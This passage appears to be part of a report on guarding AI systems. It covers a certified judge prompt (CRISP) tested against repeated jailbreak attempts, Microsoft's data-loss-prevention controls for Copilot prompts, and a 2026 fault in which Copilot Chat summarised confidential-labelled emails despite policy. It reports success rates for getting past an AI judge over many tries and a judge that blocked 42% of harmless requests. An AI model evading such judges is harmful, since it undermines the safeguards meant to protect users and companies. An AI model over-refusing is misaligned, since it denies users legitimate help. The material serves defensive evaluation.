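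The guarantee covers single attempts, but a real attacker can keep trying. In a separate test, Jawad and colleagues let attackers try up to 100 times. At least one attempt got through in 80% of cases when the judge used a prompt from an ordinary optimiser, and in at most 7% when it used CRISP's prompt with a 10% limit. But the judge was the older gpt-4o-mini, and it blocked 42% of harmless requests when using the CRISP prompt.

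The certificate also becomes invalid if the attacks, the users or the judge model change. A company that rents its judge would have to repeat the certification whenever the provider replaced the model. The method picks the certified prompt that blocks the fewest harmless requests, but it sets no limit on how many harmless requests that prompt may block.

### Confidential data in prompts

Data loss prevention (DLP) software can check what employees type into an AI assistant, using the same patterns and word lists as for email. Microsoft's version works with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a company's own emails and files. According to Microsoft, it can block a prompt that contains sensitive information, or stop Copilot from using the prompt in a web search. It can also keep Copilot from using emails from outside the company, or files and emails with a particular sensitivity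 label, which is a tag such as "Confidential" that a person or program attaches.

A rule based on labels checks a document's label instead of its contents, so an order number that looks like a card number can't trigger it. But it depends on people applying the right labels. Copilot can still quote a secret plan that nobody labelled, and it will ignore a lunch menu that somebody marked "Confidential" by mistake.

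Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) gives an example of the rule working. The site's author asked Copilot about Project Bunny, a fictitious project mentioned in a labelled email. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content because of the label, so the user still learned that the email existed.

Microsoft can apply its data security policies to prompts in an application that a company builds itself only if the application passes on a token that identifies the signed-in user. If the bank's programmers connect an assistant to the model with one shared key, the policies won't apply to what the staff type.

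Personal accounts are a larger gap. DLP software on a bank laptop may detect an employee pasting a customer list into a chatbot, but it can't detect her typing the same information into her own account on her own phone. Strict rules for the official assistant could make this more common, and the bank would then see fewer flags while more of its data went to services it didn't monitor.

### When Copilot ignored the labels

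In early 2026 the label rule failed for some emails. Willing's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* quotes Microsoft's notice to administrators, which confirms that Copilot Chat was summarising emails with a confidential label even where a DLP policy was in place. The fault affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft first detected it on 21 January and was still rolling out the fix on 10 February.

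The damage was probably limited. According to *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, Microsoft told Windows Report that users had written the emails themselves and that nobody gained access to anything they weren't already allowed to see. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that a sent email presumably includes the earlier messages in its thread, which other people may have written. The user would already have received those messages, though.

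The fault was hard for customers to notice because the policy was still switched on and a missed email doesn't trigger an alert. The Office365ITPros writer learned of it only from a reader's comment, after the fix had arrived. A company could check for such faults by putting a labelled test email in every folder, including Drafts and Sent Items, and asking Copilot about each one every week.
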